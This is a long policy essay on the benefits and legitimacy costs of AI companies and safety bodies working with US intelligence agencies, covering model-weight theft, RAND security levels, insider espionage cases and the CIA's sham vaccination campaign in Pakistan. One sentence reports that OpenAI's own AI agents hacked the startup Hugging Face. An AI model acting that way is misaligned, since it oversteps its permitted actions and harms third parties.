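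Agencies also know of undisclosed attack methods, especially zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered. An agency may know of one because it uses the flaw itself or has watched a foreign service use it. It could tell the company to disconnect the affected software until a repair exists, although the NSA's hackers may want to keep the flaw secret. This advantage is probably shrinking, because AI models can now find such flaws. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as capable of this, and Anthropic can presumably use the model to search its own network for flaws, though it still would not know which ones foreign services are exploiting.

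An agency would help against insiders mostly by vetting them. A commercial background check covers records such as past employment and criminal convictions, whereas an agency can compare a name with what it knows about foreign services and their contacts. If it finds that a foreign service has already approached an applicant, the company can keep that person away from the weights. Somebody could still recruit an employee years after the company's initial check, so the agency would have to repeat the vetting.

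### RAND's security levels

Discussions of how well AI companies protect their weights mostly rely on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in, and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each. It uses these estimates to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

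| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and never on staff devices, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
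| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a security team with experience of state attackers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights cut off from all networks except in production use, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 has two independent layers of defence, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight, because state hackers are likely to have a way through some of them that the defenders don't know about.

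Much of this is engineering that requires no help from an intelligence agency. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company can slow a thief by capping how fast data leaves the storage system. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. The cap works the same way against a Russian hacker and an angry employee. However, RAND's experts argued heatedly about the cap's value. Some called it very useful, and others thought it would be ineffective and seriously obstruct legitimate work.

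The experts agreed far more about the lower security levels than about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The researchers judged that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and expected that it "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

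That sentence is probably the most important technical argument for a tie, but it supports less than it may seem to. The national security community also includes the Pentagon and the Energy Department, whose laboratories have guarded nuclear weapon designs for decades. SL5 mostly requires trustworthy hardware, isolated buildings, vetted staff and extensive testing. A company could accept help with all of these without receiving reports based on intercepted messages.

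RAND returned to the question in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers the techniques and know-how behind the models. These are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can carry them out in her head. Experts consulted for the report rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, including amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that companies could probably start on the first three levels of protection now. The top two might need government support, such as vetting to government standards, and would restrict the travel and conversations of the companies' researchers.

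How secure the companies are today is mostly guesswork. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on SL4, but stressed that none of this was public. If the estimate is still roughly right, most companies can still do a good deal to improve security themselves. A tie with the NSA would be a poor substitute for that work, because a warning is of limited use to a company whose engineers can still copy the weights onto a laptop.

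RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It also lists extra, less well-protected copies of sensitive data as one of the ways thieves get in. If testing under Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a copy of the weights, rather than just the ability to query the model, foreign services will have one more place to steal them from. The marginal security gain from the tie could then be negative, at least for the weights.

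### Who noticed the known thefts

Public cases give some idea of how often companies have needed an intelligence agency to discover what was happening. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, an engineer who had joined Google in 2019, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) gives the prosecutors' account. Ding began uploading hundreds of files to a personal account in 2022, and within weeks a Chinese startup offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He also founded a company in China. He resigned from Google on 26 December 2023, and three days later Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as chief executive of one of the Chinese companies.

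Google then investigated, found the theft and referred it to law enforcement. It seems not to have needed an intelligence agency to discover the theft, but it did so far too late. An agency might have found it sooner if it had already been intercepting the Chinese startup's communications, but it had no particular reason to do so, and Section 702 forbids targeting anyone inside the United States, whatever their nationality. Google could have improved detection more easily by monitoring uploads more closely, or by searching Chinese business news for the names of employees with access to secrets.

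The OpenAI case moved much faster. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* describes the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room, where investigators believe it had been for about two days. On 5 October, according to prosecutors, a camera recorded Alfozan checking behind the television. OpenAI's security staff later found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with attempting to intercept conversations and faces up to five years in prison.

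The allegations are unproven, and the authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved. Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to catch up with the United States, but Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. Staff helped in this case by looking behind a television. The NSA could not have targeted Alfozan under Section 702, even while he was abroad, because he is a lawful permanent resident and therefore a US person.

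In another insider case, the Justice Department announced charges against three San Jose engineers who allegedly took trade secrets from Google and other companies and transferred confidential data to places including Iran (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*).

Intrusions from outside are harder to count. RAND cites Operation Aurora, in which hackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies. Google discovered the intrusion itself and announced in January 2010 that it had come from China. RAND also mentions one, or arguably two, leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. In each case, an outsider to whom the company had given the weights passed them on, so intercepting foreign hackers' communications would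 not have prevented either leak.

States can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Ovchinsky (2026), in *Меморандум Трампа об ИИ*, a Russian article on Trump's memorandum, reports that the White House accused China in April 2026 of distilling American models on a large scale. The American company is in the best position to notice the questions because they pass through its own service. An intelligence agency might be able to identify who is paying for the accounts that send them.

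The same applies to ordinary misuse. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) summarises a September report in which Anthropic said that the Iranian regime had used its models to track and target US Navy ships. A Chinese-linked operation had used Claude to find Uyghurs in the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies. Anthropic published these findings about its own users. Some of the year's worst incidents involved no foreign state. In July, according to Mint, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had hacked the startup Hugging Face.

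On this evidence, companies find most of the cases that become public, and the FBI makes the arrests. But the sample is badly skewed, because a company that calls the police sets off a criminal case with a published complaint, while an agency that quietly warns a company leaves no public trace. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public had never heard of the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about. Members of Congress are also unsure what has happened. Representative Ro Khanna, a senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to disclose any illicit Chinese attempts to reach the data that determines their models' abilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ترمب يعلن تشكيل فريق لتقييم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

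### The civilian alternatives

The FBI is only partly an alternative, because it is an intelligence agency as well as a police force, but a company can deal mainly with the police side. A company can report a theft without a standing agreement, and the FBI can then search homes and seize devices, which no company can do. In the Alfozan case, Mint reports that searches of his home and devices turned up similar components, as well as photographs that appeared to show reconnaissance of other parts of OpenAI's offices. Such an investigation starts with a known crime, so it will not usually prevent the first theft, but an early arrest may limit the damage.

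CISA, which warns organisations about attacks and helps them repair their systems, is in a poor state to do so. The Brennan Center found in June 2026 that the Trump administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury, which the executive order puts in charge of some of the work, understands the threats to banks but, in the Brennan Center's view, lacks the expertise to lead on AI.

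These losses make a tie with the NSA look more valuable because the civilian alternative has become worse. But the Brennan Center also reports a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025, which could hamper the agency's part in the testing scheme. The purge lowers the gain from a tie because experienced people have left and their successors may hesitate to report findings the White House would dislike. The NSA escaped the steep staff cuts, so on balance its position relative to CISA has probably improved.

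How much this matters depends on the organization, because the marginal gain is measured against its best alternative. OpenAI and Google can pay for better help than CISA's, so CISA was never their best alternative. A university laboratory or a small nonprofit that tests models has much less money for security and may have relied on CISA's free advice. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Executive Order 14409 tells CISA to make cyber tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others. A shrunken agency with those responsibilities is unlikely to have much time for a small AI safety group.

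CAISI can test whether a model's safeguards hold and how much the model would help an attacker, but it does not watch foreign networks. Its main use for this purpose is to pass on what the intelligence agencies know through a civilian channel. The halt to its publications matters less for security than for legitimacy, because companies can act on unpublished results.

For companies that can afford them, private security firms are usually the strongest alternative. They carry out staged attacks and investigate intrusions for many clients, and they can hire people who learned the work in government. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* says that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored RAND's report, so companies can hire some of the expertise behind the five levels. Irregular also tested a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, according to Mint, and found that it could carry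 out complex cyberattacks in controlled simulations. But private firms cannot intercept a foreign service's messages, compel anyone to answer questions, or check an applicant against secret files.

The government can also change the comparison by treating companies that cooperate better than those that don't. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, warn that developers who stay out of the voluntary testing framework may be disadvantaged in getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. In that case, part of the apparent gain from cooperating comes from avoiding a penalty. The cooperation may also not last. The presidential memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and it lists sharing threat intelligence among the possible exceptions, each limited to a year. Agencies may not need a contract to warn a company of a threat,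 but a company that has quarrelled with the Pentagon, as Anthropic has, should not rely on the agencies' goodwill for its security.

### The advocates' case, and the problem of checking it

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue for the alliance in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. The colleagues include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, who led RAND at the time and had earlier directed the intelligence agencies' research arm. Their argument rests on a worst case in which a hostile state builds models quite unlike any that American companies have seen and uses them for a surprise attack. They therefore think that checking those companies' products is too narrow a task, and that governments need "an independent capacity to evaluate the most dangerous risks, including risk from enemies". Defending against such models may also require "special data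 available only to governments", such as classified information and readings from government networks.

The argument that intelligence agencies can share what they learn about foreign AI is stronger than the one about stolen weights. A private firm can test a Chinese model that its maker has released, as Irregular did, but it cannot test a secret one. If a foreign military were training a model to attack power grids, spying might be the only way to find out before the attack, and AI safety researchers who didn't know about it would be designing defences against the wrong threat. Trump's memorandum already directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI. An alliance between the agencies and AI safety researchers would help some of that information reach the people who build defences.

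However, the authors do not want every company or safety group to deal with the NSA directly. They praise the British and American institutes, and describe the American one as a hub that could do classified work with the security agencies. The strongest case for using secret intelligence is thus also a case for a civilian channel, although they wrote it before the White House told CAISI to stop publishing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, more directly proposes a national "sprint" to reach SL5 that would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings. Work on the details has begun, and the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026.

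All of these arguments are about what an agency could do. Evidence of what agencies have done for AI companies is almost entirely secret, often for good reasons. If the NSA announced that it had foiled a theft by reading Marek's mail, Marek's customers would switch to another server. The targeted company may also not want its investors to know how close the thieves came. So outsiders hear general claims about the agencies' usefulness, such as the government's percentages for Section 702, but get no cases they can examine.

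Secrecy can keep the public from judging an intelligence agency's contribution for years, as Operation Aurora shows. Soon after Google disclosed the intrusion, the Washington Post reported that the company was turning to the NSA for help. EPIC asked the agency for its records of any such relationship. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. More than a decade later, the public still cannot tell whether the NSA taught Google anything that its own engineers or a private firm would not have found.

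This secrecy should make an outsider uncertain about the size of the gain. It does not justify treating the gain as zero, and the lack of publicly known thefts does not show that the agencies are preventing them. An outsider can reasonably say only that the gain is probably small against careless insiders, distillation and ordinary criminals, and could be large against a top-priority operation by a state such as China or Russia. Such operations are rare, but a single success could give the state a company's most dangerous model, so the agencies' briefings might be justified even if they produced only a few useful warnings over many years.

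A company that already receives briefings can record each warning, its date, whether its security team or a contractor already knew about it, and what the company changed as a result. After a year, it could use these records to roughly estimate its marginal gain and compare that with what the same staff time would have achieved elsewhere. It could also ask the agency for permission to publish the totals. For example, it might report that it received 40 warnings, of which three were new and led to a change. This would reveal little about sources, and outsiders would learn more from it than they have learned since 2010 about Google's relationship with the NSA.

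## What association with intelligence agencies cost other fields

Nobody seems to have measured how much trust the AI safety field loses when it works with an intelligence agency. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) is the closest attempt. It reports a RAND survey from spring 2025 that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", but among people who chose a type of body, more than half wanted a multinational or public-private partnership. The survey listed "the US government" as one option, so respondents could not say that they trusted NIST but not the NSA.

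Opinion polls about intelligence agencies don't show whether working with them reduces trust in another organisation. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (February 2026) found that 29 per cent of Americans trusted the NSA and 29 per cent distrusted it, while distrust of the CIA exceeded trust by ten points. *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (Busby, Nguyen and Slick, 2026) reports that most Americans consider the intelligence agencies vital, though opinion is increasingly partisan. But someone can consider the NSA vital and still not want it involved with the company that stores her conversations. Researchers could come closer to measuring any loss of legitimacy by describing CAISI to two random groups, mentioning the NSA's part in testing to only one, and comparing how much each group trusts CAISI.

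Until somebody does this, the best numbers come from other fields, and the most careful of them concern childhood vaccination in Pakistan.

### The CIA's sham vaccination campaign

In the summer of 2010, the CIA received intelligence that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It watched the compound by satellite and from a nearby house, but wanted proof before the United States sent soldiers into a partner country. Bin Laden's sister had died in Boston that year, so the CIA could compare her DNA with DNA from the children in the compound. To get samples, it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign.

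According to a Guardian investigation reprinted by Common Dreams (2011), the campaign began in March 2011 in a poor part of the city to make it look more authentic. Afridi hired junior health workers who did not know its purpose, and he did not tell the Pakistani health authorities. A few weeks later the team moved to Bilal Town, the rich suburb where the compound stood. The Guardian reported that the children in the poor district never got their second dose of a vaccine that usually takes three. One nurse allegedly got into the compound, but it is still unclear whether the CIA obtained any DNA there, so the ruse may have contributed almost nothing to the American operation that killed bin Laden in May.

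The Guardian published its story on 11 July 2011. The US Defense Secretary confirmed Afridi's role the following January, and a Pakistani court sentenced the doctor to 33 years in prison. Organisations that had no part in the ruse also suffered. The Pakistani government linked Save the Children to the CIA's programme and ordered it out of the country, though the charity denied any involvement, according to The Daily Beast's *CIA's Osama bin Laden Vaccine Ruse Haunts Public Health Efforts*. An alliance of 200 American aid groups wrote to the head of the CIA to protest, according to KFF's *InterAction Sends Letter To CIA Head Protesting Use Of Vaccination Plot*. The deans of twelve leading schools of public health wrote to President Obama in January 2013. In 2014 the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

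The Pakistani Taliban gained most from the story. Its leaders had claimed for years that polio vaccination was a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. This was still false after July 2011, but *Polio in Pakistan* points out that a Western power really had used a vaccination campaign to help kill a militant, which made the rest easier to believe. A Taliban religious edict of June 2012 cited Afridi as evidence that polio workers could be spies. The next month, militants began a campaign of violence that killed seventy health workers. *Collateral damage from violent incidents* also finds that attacks on Pakistan's polio workers, and their deaths and injuries, increased substantially after the CIA used a vaccination campaign.

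### What the disclosure did to vaccination

The economists Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021, *In Vaccines We Trust*) estimated the disclosure's effect on children's vaccination. They used a government household survey with records for 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, in districts containing 97 per cent of Pakistan's population. Because other things also changed in Pakistan in 2011, they compared how much vaccination changed after July of that year in districts where many people sympathised with the Taliban and in districts where few did. They measured sympathy by the 2008 vote share of the MMA, a coalition of Islamist parties with close links to the Taliban.

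Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose the vaccination rate rises from 50 to 52 per cent in a district with little Islamist support, and falls from 45 to 38 per cent in one with a lot. The first change is +2 points and the second is −7, so the estimated effect is −9. The actual calculation does this for all districts at once:

vaccinated = β × (born after disclosure × Islamist support) + district effect + birth-month effect + age effect + controls + error

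The district effect removes lasting differences between places, such as climate, and the birth-month effect removes changes that affected the whole country. With these removed, β is the change in the vaccination rate associated with one standard deviation more Islamist support, or about 11 percentage points of the vote. Most parents decide about the first polio dose within three months of birth, so children born shortly before the disclosure were only partly exposed to the news, and the main estimate leaves them out.

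| First dose | Children with a recorded dose | Change per standard deviation of Islamist support | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | −5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | −5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | −5.4 points | 19% |

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann summarise the relative fall as 12 to 20 per cent. Their published paper in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* (2022) gives more prominence to a larger figure, 23 to 39 per cent, which compares districts near the top of the range of Islamist support with districts near the bottom. Their slides from December 2020 (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2020) put the same comparison at 20 per cent, although the regression results were nearly identical, so the estimates per standard deviation are safer to quote. None of these figures is a national decline. The Daily Beast applied the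 top of the largest range to the whole country when it said that vaccination rates "dropped by two-fifths".

*The Last Mile* reports that national coverage rose from 47 per cent in 2006–07 to 54 per cent in 2012–13 and 66 per cent in 2017–18. The rise doesn't refute the study, because coverage might have risen faster without the ruse, but it does show that the damage was concentrated. The 2020 slides divide the districts into five equal groups by Islamist support. For the first polio dose, the second- and third-lowest groups did no worse than the group with the least support, within the margin of error, while the top two fell behind it by 16 and 13 points.

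The damage extended beyond vaccines to other medical care. In districts with more Islamist support, parents of sick children became less likely to consult formal medical workers, and mothers became more likely to give birth with a traditional attendant. A one-standard-deviation increase in support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, roughly doubling the average. But the case data cover only four years, and all of 2011 had to be counted as after the disclosure.

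The decline seems to have come from parents' refusal rather than a shortage of vaccinators. The number of vaccination drives did not fall more in Islamist districts, and the worst violence came after the period studied. Vaccination also fell further among girls than boys, as one would expect if parents believed the rumour about sterilisation. The effect was larger where people got their news from religious leaders and word of mouth instead of newspapers and television, so the Taliban's use of the story probably did more harm than the newspaper reports.

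One weakness of the study is that it counts a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. For polio, another 55 per cent of parents said from memory that their child had received a dose, and only 3 per cent said the child had not. If families in Islamist districts had become more likely to lose or hide their cards, this would have appeared in the data as a fall in vaccination. The study tested for this and found no significant difference, although in the quarter of the sample with the most Islamist support, the share of children with cards fell from 63 to 60 per cent.

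Anger at the American raid on Abbottabad, only ten weeks before the Guardian's story, might also have turned some of the same parents against anything they associated with the West. American drone strikes are another possible cause of the decline in vaccination. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* describes militants portraying vaccinators as spies for the drone programme, and cites a survey in which 25 per cent of people in the tribal areas trusted vaccinators, compared with 61 per cent in areas with little conflict. But vaccination had shown no separate downward trend in Islamist districts before 2011, and the drone strikes had begun years earlier. The ruse probably caused much of the decline, though the exact share is uncertain. The study also leaves out the tribal areas, where the damage may have been worst.

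New Scientist warned at the time, as Motherboard later recalled, that the ruse threatened to set back global public health by decades. The measured effect faded sooner. The gap was smaller among children born after mid-2012, perhaps because vaccinators had begun to work with religious leaders and to carry books and videos in which clerics endorsed the vaccines. Children born around the time of the disclosure remained less vaccinated. Some distrust also lasted or returned. *Collateral damage from violent incidents* cites a survey in which more parents in Karachi and Pishin said in 2020 than in 2012 that they had ever refused polio drops.

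### Students, writers, anthropologists and psychologists

No comparable estimates exist for other fields, but several cases have clear outcomes. In February 1967 the magazine Ramparts revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the US National Student Association since the early 1950s. The association represented American students at home and at international meetings, where the CIA wanted a counterweight to Soviet-backed student groups. A few of its officers knew about the money and had signed secrecy agreements, but most students did not know. President Johnson ordered a review, and within weeks his administration adopted a policy against covert funding of American educational and voluntary organisations. The association cut its ties to the CIA and continued until 1978, when it merged with another student group.

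The Congress for Cultural Freedom, which supported anti-communist writers and artists from 1950, suffered more. It sponsored magazines such as Encounter in London, and the CIA paid much of the cost through foundations. The press reported the CIA funding in 1966, and a former CIA official confirmed it in 1967. The poet Stephen Spender and the critic Frank Kermode then resigned as editors of Encounter, saying they had been misled about the money. The Congress changed its name and got new funding from the Ford Foundation, but it never regained its influence and closed in 1979. Many of its writers had sincerely held the views they published, but after 1967 they could not easily prove it.

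From 2007 the US Army's Human Terrain System openly placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan to help officers understand the local population. That October the board of the American Anthropological Association condemned the programme, because Afghan villagers could hardly refuse an interview freely in front of armed soldiers and the Army might use their answers to choose targets. The board also feared that people elsewhere would mistake other anthropologists for military informants. Three of the programme's social scientists died from attacks in the field, and the Army closed it in 2014. The programme struggled to recruit anthropologists. Nobody appears to have measured whether villagers elsewhere became less willing to talk to anthropologists, but the association's early public condemnation may have protected the rest of the field.

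In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that psychologists could ethically assist in national-security interrogations, at a time when the United States was abusing prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and in secret CIA prisons. Most of the task force's members had military or intelligence connections. Ten years later David Hoffman, a lawyer the association had hired to investigate, concluded that its officials had colluded with the Pentagon to keep the ethics rules loose. Some of the people he named dispute this and sued for defamation. Several senior staff left in 2015, and the association's council voted, with one member against, to bar psychologists from such interrogations. The relationship with the Pentagon also damaged the association's reputation, although most of its members had not chosen that relationship and many had opposed it for years.

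### The Peace Corps and the NSA's free software

The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers to work in other countries, decided at the start to keep its distance from intelligence agencies. It permanently rejects anyone who has worked for the CIA, and generally makes people from other intelligence agencies wait at least ten years. The rule excludes some good applicants who would never have spied, but a country director can explain it to a suspicious mayor in one sentence, and the mayor doesn't have to judge any volunteer's character.

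The rule has not ended the suspicion, because an organisation can control whom it hires more easily than what other officials ask of its people. In 2008 it emerged that an American embassy official in Bolivia had asked Peace Corps volunteers to report on Cubans and Venezuelans they met. Peace Corps staff told the volunteers to ignore him, and the State Department called the request a mistake, but the incident strengthened the Bolivian government's complaints about American spying.

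These cases are a biased sample of ties to intelligence agencies, because ties that do little damage rarely make the news. One tie that did little damage involved Security-Enhanced Linux, software that limits what each program on a computer can do. The NSA developed it and released the code openly in 2000, and the developers of Linux, a free operating system, adopted it in 2003. Google began building it into Android phones in 2013, the year of the Snowden disclosures, and made it a standard part of Android's defences in 2014. Some users objected to having the NSA's work on their phones, but the engineers who mattered most to the project continued to trust it.

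Developers could read and change every line of the NSA's code and reject its later contributions. NIST fared worse in the same years with a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted for its cryptographic standards. After reports in 2013 that the NSA had planted a weakness in the generator, NIST withdrew it and had to defend its other standards.

### What made the cost large

| Case | Secrecy | People misled | Harm to people the field served | Outcome |
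|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham vaccination | About four months | Parents, health workers, Pakistani officials | Missed doses, then lower vaccination | Large measured loss, partial recovery |
| National Student Association | About 15 years | Most students | Possible risk to foreign students | Survived without CIA money |
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | About 16 years | Many writers and editors | Little direct harm | Lost its name and influence, later closed |
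| Human Terrain System | None | Nobody, as far as is known | Possible use of interviews for targeting | The profession disowned it |
| American Psychological Association | Up to ten years | Most members | Support for abusive interrogations | Leaders left, new ban |
| Security-Enhanced Linux | None after release | Nobody, as far as is known | None known | Wide adoption |

The table suggests that deception matters more than how long a secret lasts, though six cases are too few to separate the causes, especially because secrecy and deception usually came together. The vaccination ruse was exposed within months, yet its harm is the best documented of the six. The student association kept its secret for some 15 years and survived. Late disclosure mainly increases the number of people who took part unknowingly and then have to explain themselves.

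A tie to a military or intelligence agency can damage a field's legitimacy even without deception if it might harm the people the field works with. The anthropologists knew what the Army was doing and objected because it might endanger the people they interviewed. Psychologists have a similar duty not to harm the people they examine. The writers around the Congress for Cultural Freedom had no vulnerable clients, and its collapse had more to do with its claim to be independent. A field that asks people to trust its independence can therefore lose much of that trust through secret funding, even if the money doesn't change what it says.

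The Pakistani case adds another condition, an organised opponent with an accusation ready. The Guardian's story might have done much less damage if the Taliban had not spent years calling vaccinators foreign agents. Before agreeing to a tie, an AI safety group could write down the worst accusation its critics already make and ask whether the tie would make any of it true.

### How far the comparison applies to AI safety

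An openly announced security partnership lacks the deception that made the vaccination ruse so damaging. If CAISI says that NSA staff help to test models, the people who deal with CAISI can learn this from CAISI itself. The partnership also serves a purpose that the AI safety field shares, whereas finding bin Laden did not help the children of Abbottabad. The fall of 12 to 20 per cent is therefore not a sound basis for predicting a similar loss for AI safety.

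Announcing a partnership does not make its terms public. Any engineer can inspect the NSA's Linux code, but outsiders still can't read the government's testing framework for frontier models. If the terms later proved objectionable, a company that had praised the framework would look dishonest or naive, even if it had never lied.

The closest equivalent to the sham vaccination would be a safety measure that an agency used to collect information. AI companies already scan users' conversations for signs of misuse, such as attempts to make weapons. If an agency secretly used the same scans to find people who interested it for other reasons, users would have good reason to distrust every later safety check. Sharing information about hackers' methods carries much less of this risk because it doesn't require handing over users' conversations.

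A loss of trust in AI safety would also be slower to appear and harder to measure than the loss of trust in vaccines was in Pakistan. A parent can refuse a vaccine at the door, and the refusal shows up in a survey within a year or two, but most people have no such choice about AI safety. Some closer comparisons come from technology firms, which lost foreign sales after 2013, and from Google, where staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract.

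Americans were evenly split over the NSA in YouGov's poll, which suggests that an open tie to the agency might have little effect on the average American's view of an AI safety group. In Pakistan, though, the average was a poor guide, because vaccination rose nationally while the most suspicious districts fell behind. To measure its own loss of legitimacy, an AI safety group should survey the people whose cooperation it needs and who are most likely to object, rather than the general public.

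The AI case could be worse because it could last longer and reach more people. Afridi's campaign lasted weeks in one city, although the news of it affected a whole country. A partnership with the NSA could last for decades, under directors not yet appointed, and involve products that people use all over the world. Each new surveillance scandal would remind those people of the partnership, whether or not the AI work was involved. A group can also expect to suffer for ties it did not choose, as Save the Children did.

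More encouragingly, vaccination in Pakistan had begun to recover among children born after mid-2012, well before the White House announced the CIA's promise in 2014. If the study's explanation is right, parents changed their minds because clerics they already trusted had looked into the vaccines and approved them. An AI safety body that works with the NSA would similarly need people whom its critics trust and who have been allowed to read the agreement.

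## Judging the cost among civil-liberties groups

In the United States, the people best placed to vouch for such an agreement work for civil-liberties groups. Five groups have led much of the opposition to Section 702. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) litigates on all kinds of constitutional rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) represents technology users and gets most of its money from small donations by its more than 30,000 members. EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) work on privacy and internet policy in Washington. The Brennan Center, at New York University's law school, does research and campaigns. All five have fought warrantless surveillance under presidents of both parties, so their approval would matter to people who trust neither the NSA nor the AI companies.

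### What the groups can give or withhold

The groups try to build and break majorities in Congress. On 29 April 2026, 42 House Democrats voted for the three-year renewal of Section 702. In June, Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, published a letter in which the ACLU, Common Cause and dozens of local organisations expressed alarm at that vote. On 11 June, only seven Democrats voted for the short extension. Pulte's appointment probably explains most of the drop, so it is weak evidence that the groups can sway votes.

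Some Republicans vote the same way. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports that Mike Lee, Rand Paul, Josh Hawley and four other Republican senators voted against renewal on 5 June. In 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also introduced a bill to require government testing of advanced AI models. Defending warrantless searches would not help a group win Hawley's vote for such testing.

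The groups also sue for government records, as the ACLU did in April 2024 when it sought records of how the NSA uses AI, according to Common Dreams. The Freedom of Information Act covers the NSA but not an AI safety nonprofit, so the ACLU or EPIC could sue the agency for its copy of any agreement with the nonprofit. Their lawyers could also help a nonprofit that wanted the agreement published but could not persuade the agency to release it.

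The five groups have been less prominent on AI safety bills. California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have made developers of the most advanced models assess the risk of catastrophic harm. The California Assembly's analysis lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice as sponsors, and industry associations as opponents. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the bill's cost and to the liability it would create. The governor vetoed the bill. Encode Justice and others then sponsored a milder bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025. The Assembly's summary of SB 53 mentions a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups in support. Neither document names any of the five groups, though some may have belonged to the coalition.

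Both bills came before Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a central role in model testing, so a tie to the agency cannot explain the groups' low profile. That low profile does limit what the AI safety field could lose, since the field cannot lose votes and endorsements it never had. The larger risk is to future support, such as support for a federal testing law.

EFF would probably oppose some versions of that law no matter who ran the tests. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), EFF's written testimony to a House cybersecurity subcommittee on 4 June, argues that companies should be free to release new models without government permission. It calls limits on releases "neither appropriate nor necessary", because the government could reduce the danger by securing its own systems. An AI safety group that favours mandatory approval before release would still disagree with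 EFF about this even if it cut every tie to the NSA.

### The argument from labour cost

EFF's deeper objection concerns how much work it takes to watch people. Guariglia told the subcommittee that privacy used to rely largely on the practical difficulty of surveillance, which took hundreds of employees and even airline hangars to store the files. Suppose an agency holds 500,000 messages. An analyst reading one a minute would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years, so she reads only those she has a reason to open. A language model could sort all of them in far less time, so the agency would no longer have to choose which messages to examine.

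The objection to an alliance can be set out in four steps:

1. The cost of labour has limited surveillance in places where the law did not.
2. Language models remove most of that cost.
3. The rules on surveillance assume human analysts, and Congress has not rewritten them.
4. A body that improves the agencies' access to AI therefore increases the amount of surveillance they can carry out, even if it meant only to improve security.

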